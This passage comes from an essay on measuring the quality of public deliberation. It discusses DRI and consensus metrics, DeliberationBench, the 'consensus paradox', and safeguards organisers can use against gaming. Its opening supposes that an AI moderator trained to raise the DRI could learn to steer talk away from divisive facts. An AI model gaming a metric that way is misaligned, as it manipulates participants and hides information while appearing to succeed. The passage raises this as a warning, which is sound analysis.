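AI moderators would make the problem harder to spot. A model trained to raise the DRI might learn to change the subject whenever someone mentioned a divisive fact, even if nobody intended it to. For similar reasons, *DeliberationBench* warns against using its benchmark as a training target.

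Rewarding agreement can also make deliberation worse. Estlund and Landemore report the criticism that when consensus is the goal, people conform for strategic reasons or pressure one another to agree. They suggest treating consensus at most as a welcome by-product of trying to find the truth or understand the issue. In *The consensus paradox*, Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer argue that even a well-founded consensus can harm later discussion, because once people agree, they stop developing new arguments, forget the old ones and become afraid to dissent.

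Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer give the example of a parliament that agrees to ban abortion because it considers an embryo a human being. If nobody challenges that argument for years, the parliament will be badly prepared when it has to decide on embryo research. An AI developer could have the same problem if it relied on a forum's consensus about chatbots to set rules for agents that can spend a user's money. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer present these effects as predictions to be tested. The danger is probably greatest for measures that reward endorsement of a single text, and smaller for S and the DRI, which can rise while people still disagree about what to do.

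Organisers can limit gaming by having a separate group write the quiz and survey statements, keep them secret until the forum ends, and report the answers of everyone who attended, including those who left early. That would make it harder to coach participants on the questions or leave inconvenient participants out of the results. It would not reveal that the forum had left out a fact or failed to invite a group unless the survey's writers had thought of that fact or group themselves.
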